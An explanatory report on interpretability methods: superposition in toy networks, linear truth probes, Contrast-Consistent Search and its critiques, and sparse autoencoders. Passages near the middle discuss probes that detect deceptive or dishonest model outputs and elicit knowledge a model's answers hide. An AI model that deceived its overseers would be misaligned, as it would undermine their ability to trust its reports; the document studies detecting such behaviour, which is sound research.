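# Feature Directions Found by Gradient Descent in Small Neural Networks, and Whether the Method Scales to Large Ones

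## What a feature direction is and why small networks are studied first

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The network takes numbers that encode an input and passes them through layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using the network's parameters, to produce numbers that encode an answer. Training sets the parameters automatically, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate numbers stand for. One common approach is to look for directions in the space of these intermediate numbers, where each direction stands for one concept, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually find the directions by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network.

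Most of these methods first worked in small networks, which range from toy networks with a handful of units to language models with tens of millions of parameters. People most want to understand large models, meaning language models with billions of parameters or more.

### Activations, directions and neurons

While a network processes an input, each layer holds a list of numbers called its activation. A list of two numbers defines an arrow from the origin to a point in a plane. A list of 4,000 numbers defines an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the same arithmetic applies.

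A feature is a property of the input, or of what the network is about to do, that the network represents internally. A feature direction is a direction in activation space along which the activation moves in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. The dot product h·d measures how far an activation h points along a direction d. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (3, 4) and (1, 0) is 3, which is how far (3, 4) extends along the horizontal axis. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. This report calls h·d the reading of a feature.

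A direction whose reading correlates with a concept may still play no part in what the network does. Researchers test whether it plays a part by changing the activation along that direction and letting the network continue from there. Ablation sets the reading to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so if d has length 1, the activation h becomes h − (h·d)d. Steering adds a multiple of d to the activation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that ablated a single direction separating positive from negative text. This removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy at classifying sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review sentences. Nearly half of that loss came from ablating the direction at commas alone, which carry no sentiment of their own.

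The architecture of a language model singles out some directions in its activation space. Language models are transformers, whose MLP layers apply an activation function separately to each number in a list. A simple example is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Each number that goes through the function is a neuron, and each neuron is an axis of the activation space. Other parts of a transformer have no such axes. One is the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that one could rotate a space like this, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have exactly the same network. A feature there therefore has no reason to line up with an axis.

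Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to curves and little else, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons responding to only one thing were rare in large language models, though later researchers have disputed this. If features do not line up with individual neurons, one has to search among all the other directions, and there are infinitely many.

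### One procedure, two uses

Gradient descent makes some quantity small by adjusting the numbers it depends on. The quantity is the loss. Its gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number rises, so the procedure nudges every number a little the opposite way, computes the gradient again, and repeats:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

In training, the adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and the loss measures how badly the network does its task, such as predicting the next word. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers of a large language model estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time. The parameters stay fixed after training.

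Interpretability researchers then use gradient descent a second time, on the frozen network. They run the network on many inputs, record the activation vector h at some layer for each input, and define a new loss in which only the entries of a direction d are adjustable. The loss might measure how badly h·d predicts the true-or-false label a human gave each sentence.

These two uses of gradient descent have different objectives. Training adjusts the network's arithmetic to lower the task loss. The search looks for a direction with whatever property the researcher wrote into the new loss, called the selection property here. It always returns the best-scoring direction it found, whether or not the network uses that direction.

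### The linear representation hypothesis

The search has a chance only if features really do lie along directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do. In symbols,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where h is the activation, w₁ is the direction for feature 1, f₁ is how strongly feature 1 is present, and so on. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen".

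In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduced the hypothesis to two properties. Features combine by addition, and a stronger feature means a longer arrow in the same direction. The 2022 statement had also treated every feature as one-dimensional, but Olah dropped that condition because some features may need several dimensions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have linear representations, from a strong version, in which all do. They report that the strong version is false for some models. The weak version has considerable support. For example, steering often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. The weak version is enough to make searching for directions worthwhile, but a concept that a search fails to find might be missing from the network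 or present in a form that no direction captures.

The word "direction" is also ambiguous. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector along which a network writes a feature from the vector that best reads it back. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These vectors are far from perpendicular, so a happy text with no cats in it still scores 0.6 along the cat direction. The vector (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0. The best direction for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the right direction for steering with it, and a search that rewards detection may well return only the direction for detecting.

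### Superposition

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a space of 4,000 dimensions has room for 4,000. Large language models seem to need more than their dimensions allow. Elhage and colleagues argue that these models presumably store information about more minor public figures than they have neurons, and people are only one kind of thing they represent. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each feature then causes a small false reading on others, which researchers call interference. If the hypothesis is right, some neurons would be polysemantic, because with more features than axes, some axes have to respond to several features.

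The idea is plausible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most features are also sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so few can interfere at any one time. Garg and colleagues showed that if at most k out of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature by a dot product to within a fixed error. They also proved that the number cannot be much smaller. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling the number of features active at once multiplies them by about four.

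This result concerns which arrangements exist. Elhage and colleagues studied the empirical question of whether gradient descent ever finds one.

### Toy Models of Superposition

They built a very small network and fed it features that they had made up. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature. With probability S the number is 0, and otherwise it is a random value between 0 and 1, so S measures how sparse the features are. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

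h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i is the direction for feature i, so h is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature, exactly as the linear representation hypothesis has it. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each column in turn, which gives one reading per feature. The list b holds an adjustable offset for each reading. Training minimises the importance-weighted squared error,

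L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over inputs and features, where the importance Iᵢ fixes how much mistakes on feature i count. Nothing in this loss asks for superposition. The network is free to ignore any feature it has no room for.

A small example shows how three features can fit into two dimensions without error when only one is active. Suppose b is zero and the three feature directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of them is then the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then h equals the first direction and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input exactly.

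Errors appear when features are on at the same time. With features 1 and 2 both on, each one's output gets 1 from itself and −0.5 from the other, so it is 0.5 instead of 1. With all three on, the arrows cancel, so h and the output are both zero.

Whether the triangle is the better arrangement therefore depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is fully on with probability p and otherwise off, independently of the rest, and all three matter equally. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network could instead give two features perpendicular directions and always output the average, p, for the third, with an error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error when p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.05 its error is about a twelfth of the alternative's. Without the ReLU, the triangle's error is 1.5p + 1.5p², which is worse than the alternative at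 every p. This matches the general finding of Elhage and colleagues that a purely linear network never gains from superposition, whereas with ReLU, negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active.

The triangle also shows why ablation and steering can have side effects. If only feature 2 is on, ablating feature 1's direction still changes the activation, because the two directions point partly away from each other. The reading of feature 2 drops from 1 to 0.75. Steering with feature 1's direction at strength 1 instead lowers the reading from 1 to 0.5.

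### What gradient descent found

In the smallest of the main demonstrations, Elhage and colleagues used a network with fifteen adjustable numbers and two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and still left out the least important one. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network represented more features as they became less likely to be active together, with two or more active on about 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity and only about 8% at 90%.

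The pentagon has one small disadvantage compared with the triangle, which is that its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature gives each neighbour a false reading of about +0.31. ReLU doesn't remove this reading because it is positive. The trained networks learned slightly negative offsets in b, which push these false readings below zero, and slightly longer directions, which compensate for what the offsets subtract from the correct readings.

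An experiment with twenty features in five dimensions, each feature 30% less important than the one before, showed the same pattern. A comparison network without the ReLU kept the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same on dense data. As sparsity rose, it began to store extra features in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones, and in the sparsest runs no feature had a dimension to itself. An experiment with eighty features in twenty dimensions appeared to show the same pattern on a larger scale.

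With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed separate groups: opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In a triangle, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension, as in the example above. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features must divide into separate subspaces like this if they use all the available capacity.

Small networks also developed polysemantic neurons. The network above has no neurons in its middle layer, because no activation function acts on h. Elhage and colleagues added an activation function there and used ten features and five neurons. When the data was dense, each neuron represented a single feature. As the features became sparser, first some and then all of the neurons represented several. In a network this small, one can read from the weights which features a polysemantic neuron mixes and see what the network gains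 by mixing them.

### What small networks offer, and what may not carry over

Such a network is useful because the experimenters planted its features, so they can check any direction a search finds against the column of W it should match. No large model comes with a known list of features. Elhage and colleagues call superposition the "ground truth" of the toy model, not just a convenient description of it. Researchers can go further and write a network's weights by hand, or compile a simple program into them, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing interpretability methods on such networks.

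Small networks also take so little compute that they can be trained many times. Gradient descent often got stuck in suboptimal arrangements, so for the ten-feature experiment the team trained 1,000 networks at each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. Nobody can train a large model that many times. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI used their own code to reproduce many of the main results from an early draft.

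Some cases are small enough to check completely. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues listed three natural arrangements, calculated the exact loss of each for every combination of sparsity and importance, and compared the arrangements with the lowest loss to what training produced. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved for the whole loss surface and found an arrangement they had missed, in which the two features point the same way.

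These results may not hold in real models. The original team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guessed that superposition itself and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would carry over, but they were much less sure about the polygons and what they had seen during training. Sharkey and colleagues also worry that by practising on toy models, the field may end up with methods that work only on them.

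So far the guess has held up fairly well. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the same toy network to predict that when features are in strong superposition, the loss due to interference should fall in proportion to 1/m as the number of dimensions m grows. They then examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. The average squared overlap between token directions in the models' final layer shrank roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. This is good evidence that large models use superposition. It is weaker evidence that anyone can separate the superposed features, because the experimenters could list the tokens beforehand but could not do the same for the features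 of interest in the middle layers.

The polygons have held up less well. The made-up features in the main 2022 runs were independent, whereas real features are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. When dimensions were scarce, or when training penalised large weights, related words formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle. Interference between related words was often helpful. For example, the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which was usually correct. A method that assumes features interfere little with each other could fail on data like these, and the problem appears even in the toy network when its inputs are more realistic.

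*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the effort to separate superposed features in language models, chiefly with sparse autoencoders, to the 2022 results and growing frustration over polysemantic neurons. That effort and its rivals differ mainly in their selection property, which may be agreement with labels, logical consistency, sparsity, causal effect on the output or, for methods that split up the weights, how few parts each input needs. The open question is whether searches that recover planted features in a network with fifteen parameters still find a network's own features when it has billions of parameters, it reasons over many steps and the correct features aren't known in advance.

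## Directions fitted to labels or to logical consistency

The most direct way to choose a direction is to fit it to labels. Researchers pick a property, label a set of inputs for it, and look for the direction in the network's activations that best predicts the labels. They call the resulting classifier a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer of a network contributes. They found that the classes were easier to separate in deeper layers.

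### How a linear probe works

Suppose the property is truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fed language models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", labelled each one true (1) or false (0), and recorded the activation h at the final full stop in every layer. A linear probe turns each activation into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

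Here w is the direction, b is an offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. A true statement with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30. Each step adds a small multiple of a statement's activations to w if the statement is true and its p is too low, and subtracts a small multiple if it is false and its p is too high.

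A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit a few hundred labels by accident, so researchers score it on statements they kept out of the fitting. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A simpler method, which needs no gradient descent, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. This difference of means and a probe fitted by cross-entropy can return different directions even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). If happy texts are equally common with and without cats, happiness averages out and the difference of means is exactly (1, 0). *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains that when a direction can separate the classes completely,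 the probe converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between them. In the example, if each feature is either fully on or fully off, that is the detecting direction, (1, −0.75).

Marks and Tegmark found signs of this difference in LLaMA-2 models. They shifted the models' activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary along directions fitted to statements about cities. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. At 13 billion parameters, the difference of means scored 0.85 and the fitted probe 0.33, although the two classified the statements about equally well. At 70 billion, the scores were 0.81 and 0.61.

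### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

The best-known probing experiment in a small network uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of their opponent's discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

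Replaying a game shows whether each tile is black, white or empty, so Li and colleagues could use these labels to test whether the network tracked the board. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the error of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer and a ReLU got the error down to 1.7%. The team concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

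*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but labelled each tile as the current player's colour ("mine"), the opponent's ("yours") or empty. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were black, white or empty.

Both sets of labels carry the same information, because the number of moves played determines whose turn it is. But a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. If the network represents "mine" along some direction, black discs shift the activation one way on odd turns and the opposite way on even turns, so no single w can classify both as "black". A linear probe can still separate empty tiles from full ones. About 53% of tiles in the data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty tile and assigned colours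 to the rest at random would be about 76% accurate, close to the accuracy of the black-or-white probes.

The network also used the new directions to predict moves. Adding one of them to the activations to turn a "yours" tile into a "mine" tile changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board, with 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when nothing was added.

The choice of label determined what the experimenters found. The 2022 probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. Experimenters cannot tell from a failed probe alone whether the label was wrong or the network has no linear representation. There are only a few natural ways to describe an Othello tile, and somebody eventually tried the right one, but there is no such short list for the variables a large model might represent. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that probing finds only concepts that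 someone has already defined well enough to label.

### What an accurate probe leaves open

Even an accurate probe may read a direction that the network does not use. For example, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a follow-up on Othello, reports that a one-layer version of the network made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of deeper versions. But changing the network's representation of the board along the probe directions showed that the one-layer version did not use them to choose its moves, while a four-layer version did.

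A probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the label. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found probes in layers 4 to 10 that separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. The same probes misclassified nearly every statement that contained "not". The problem went away in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their negations helps, because a feature such as "these two words often go together" then stops predicting the label. Paraphrasing is another useful check. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a direction for dishonest answers whose AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded.

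### Replacing labels with logic

A further difficulty with truth is that the labels record what people believe, so they don't help where people are wrong or cannot check the answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that uses no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

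CCS starts from yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It records the activation for each version, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the versions would be the last word. A linear probe gives each version a probability of being true, and gradient descent minimises

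[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. It would also be zero for a probe that always answered 0.5, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The empty answer of 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

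Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts the answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

They tested six language models, among them the 11-billion-parameter T5, on ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of those datasets. Average accuracy over the other five was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for asking the model directly, and 83.7% for a probe fitted to labels. In one model, adding examples with wrong answers to the prompt lowered the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was encouraging because the aim was to find out what a model has learned even when its output is false.

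### The objection that anything prominent will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued that CCS has no particular tendency to find knowledge. Their first theorem shows that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a banana. The probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is exactly zero. A second theorem, for a symmetrical version of the loss, shows that one can turn any CCS probe into a classifier for an arbitrary property without changing its loss.

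The theorems prove that such probes exist, but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe cannot compute every function, and gradient descent might not find the bad probes. For example, a direction that only detects the word "banana" would not work, because the word appears in both versions of the question and the two probabilities would be equal. The network has to represent the combination of the word and the answer.

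Their experiments showed that large models contain usable distractors. They tested T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of it, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, fitting 50 probes per method from different random starts. In one test, they asked Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and a substantial number of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the random word with 100% accuracy. In a more natural test, the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a third test, the prompt stated only that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics.

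The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that logical consistency explains which directions CCS finds. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the differences between the paired activations vary most, yet it agreed with CCS far more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Probes fitted to labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right information, but the unsupervised searches found directions that tracked something else.

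Farquhar and colleagues suspect that many features in a model behave like truth, and there may be too many for a person to go through them and pick the right one. Representing what many different groups and individuals believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own.

### Repairs since 2023

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito et al., 2024) tries to fix the step that subtracts averages by sorting the pairs of activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This handles a distractor that forms clean clusters. For example, if all the "Banana" prompts fall into one cluster, the combination of that word with "Yes" is constant within it, and subtracting the average removes it. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds a check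 that the probe's answers reverse when the statement is negated, although a probe that tracks Alice's opinions could also pass.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, offered an explanation of why prominence matters so much. They tested Llama-2-7B with each term of the loss removed in turn. On film reviews, the full method got 87% right. It still got 81% without the consistency term, but only 60% without the confidence term. Confident probabilities need large readings, so the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. They proposed looking instead for directions where the paired readings cancel relative to how much they vary. This version has an exact solution that does not depend on a random start, and it performed about as well as CCS. However, it finds whatever the pairs contrast most cleanly, so the result depends on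 how the pairs are written.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites the objection to CCS and searches for labels instead of a direction. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. The results matched or exceeded training on human labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which this can work because the pretrained model acts as a prior that favours simple explanations of the data. But the simplest explanation could concern some property other than truth.

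Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran the broadest test so far, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. The methods included CCS, PCA, a relative of coherence maximisation that needs less compute, and probes fitted to labels on an easy task. One dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered scores by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that more prominent distractors do more damage. Another dataset consisted of political claims. When the task was to identify the factually correct claims, every method except combinations of many PCA directions still sorted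 them more by political leaning than by accuracy. Adding labels from an easy task to the CCS loss helped only partly.

The objection still applies to these datasets, though they are far more realistic than the banana and shed examples. CCS often works when truth is the main difference between the paired texts, but without labels it is hard to tell whether that condition holds.

### How readability changes with model size

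Truth directions can appear even in a toy network. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to accompany other true statements. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones with a linear boundary, which improved its predictions of what came next.

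Among large models, the direction that separates true from false statements becomes more consistent across statement types as size increases. Marks and Tegmark compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" with statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-7B, the main visible clusters reflected surface details such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated within both sets, but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, one direction separated true from false statements in both sets.

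*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) argues that abstract concepts have linear representations only in sufficiently large models. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues found that probes for deceptive arguments performed at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters and were 70–80% accurate above 7 billion. Accuracy exceeded 90% in versions trained to reason. The team also repeatedly removed the direction they had found and fitted another, and counted between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that its direction is the only one.

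The most systematic measurements suggest a gradual slope. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted probes to 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels. Their true and false statements differed only in the words that decided the answer. They defined error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error on truth fell from 0.18 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.056 in the 72-billion version, following

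error ≈ 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling in size multiplied the error by about 0.86. In the other families the factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. These figures come from a probe that reads every layer at every token, but a plain linear probe on one layer followed the same kind of law.

Probes also needed many more labels in smaller models. The probe needed about 8,200 labels in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and 240 in the largest, to get halfway from guessing to its best score. According to the fitted curves, a probe with 1,000 labels would have an error of 0.46 in the smallest model, hardly better than guessing, and 0.14 in the largest. An apparent threshold may therefore partly reflect how many labels the experimenters had.

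Some of the gain with size may come from the additional facts that larger models have learned rather than from tidier geometry, since no probe can read the truth of a statement from a network that has no information about it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.795 in small language models on facts that the models had often learned, against 0.656 on a more ambiguous set. Wu and Wei also fitted a separate probe for every task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, probes fitted to one task generally fail on others, apart from some transfer between tasks that involve recalling facts.

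Wu and Wei also measured the slope only in models much larger than the networks where anyone knows the right answer. Their smallest model is about twenty times the size of Othello-GPT. Labelled probes clearly scale in the sense that they get more accurate as models grow, but they find only properties that somebody thought to label.

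## Directions chosen for sparsity in small networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild the first network's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to use only a few of them for each activation, so sparsity is the property that selects the directions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, and a dictionary that can rebuild activations from a few parts might contain those directions.

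### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each entry in the dictionary is a unit called a latent, and there are usually more latents than numbers in the activation. An encoder calculates how active each latent is:

f = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

A decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's activity:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild it. E is a table of weights with one row per latent, b holds one offset per latent, and c is a vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The direction dᵢ of latent i is a column of the decoder's weight table. Gradient descent adjusts all of these to minimise

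L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

averaged over millions or billions of recorded activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. ReLU keeps every latent at zero or above, so the penalty is simply proportional to total latent activity. It pushes every active latent down equally hard, and a latent that does little to reduce the error ends up at zero.

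The directions dᵢ must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every latent and double every direction, which would leave ĥ unchanged and halve the penalty.

Researchers treat the decoder columns as the feature directions because the decoder's equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis. If training succeeds, dᵢ is the vector that the network writes when a feature is present, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The encoder rows only have to detect features, so they can tilt away from other features that would cause false readings, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found that latents with similar decoder columns had encoder rows that were further apart. In a replication published with the article, Neel Nanda found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's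 encoder and decoder weights.

### What the penalty rewards

Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, and training favors the one with the lowest penalty. In the toy network, the three feature directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, at strength 1, a dictionary made of the true directions rebuilds each activation with one latent at strength 1, so the penalty is 1.

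Perpendicular axes can also reconstruct everything. Latents cannot be negative, so this takes four of them, pointing right, left, up and down. If the first feature points right, its penalty is still 1. The second points along (−0.5, 0.87), so it activates "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37. The third also has a penalty of 1.37. Both dictionaries have zero error, but the true directions have the lower penalty.

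Building a vector of length 1 out of other vectors of length 1 takes a total strength of at least 1, so no dictionary can do better. The total is exactly 1 only if all the vectors used point in the same direction as the one being built. The dictionary with the lowest total strength therefore has a latent pointing along every activation that commonly occurs. When features appear one at a time, those activations are the feature directions.

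When features appear together, the same rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose features 1 and 2 always fire together at strength 1, and their directions add up to a vector of length 1 that points halfway between them. One merged latent along that vector has a sparsity penalty of 1, while the true pair has a penalty of 2. If the two features were perpendicular, the merged latent's penalty would be 1.41, which is still less than 2.

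Even with the right directions, the penalty makes the latents too weak, a problem called shrinkage. A comment on an early report about the method gives an example in which a single latent is used to reconstruct the number 2 and λ is 1. The loss for an output x is then (2 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5 rather than at 2.

Later designs fix this by limiting how many latents are active without penalising how strongly they activate. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A gated autoencoder uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is on and another to set its strength, and penalises only the first. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets a latent to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. All three designs still favour merging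 features, because a merged feature needs one active latent where separate features would need two.

### Tests with planted features

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested whether the method recovers directions they had planted. They generated 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding up about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They scored a dictionary by finding the decoder column closest to each planted direction and averaging the cosine similarities, so that a perfect dictionary scores 1.

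The autoencoder recovered the planted directions almost completely, which surprised the team because they had thought it might find another dictionary that reconstructed the data equally well. Recovery was good across an almost tenfold range of penalty weights and for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size. But low reconstruction error did not guarantee recovery, because with too weak a penalty the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well from the wrong directions.

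Nobody can calculate the recovery score for a real network, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for substitutes, such as the point at which the dictionary has more latents than it needs and some never activate. These substitutes worked on the artificial data. When they trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, the same measurements looked quite different, and the team could not tell whether it had found the model's features. Sharkey later wrote that these autoencoders had probably not trained for long enough.

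The planted features were also only loosely correlated. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 blog post, tested a case where merging features improves sparsity. Each input combined one feature from each of two pairs, like an object that is either red or green and either a circle or a square. A toy network with two dimensions stored red and green in opposite directions, and circle and square in opposite directions at right angles to the colors. The direction for a green circle was therefore halfway between those for "green" and "circle".

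The autoencoders mostly learned latents for the four combinations instead of the four features. In one set of five runs, only one run found any of the true features. Varying both the learning rate and the penalty weight a hundredfold did not produce a dependable fix. Penalizing decoder columns that were not perpendicular did not help either, because the four combination directions are arranged just like the true feature directions, but rotated by 45 degrees.

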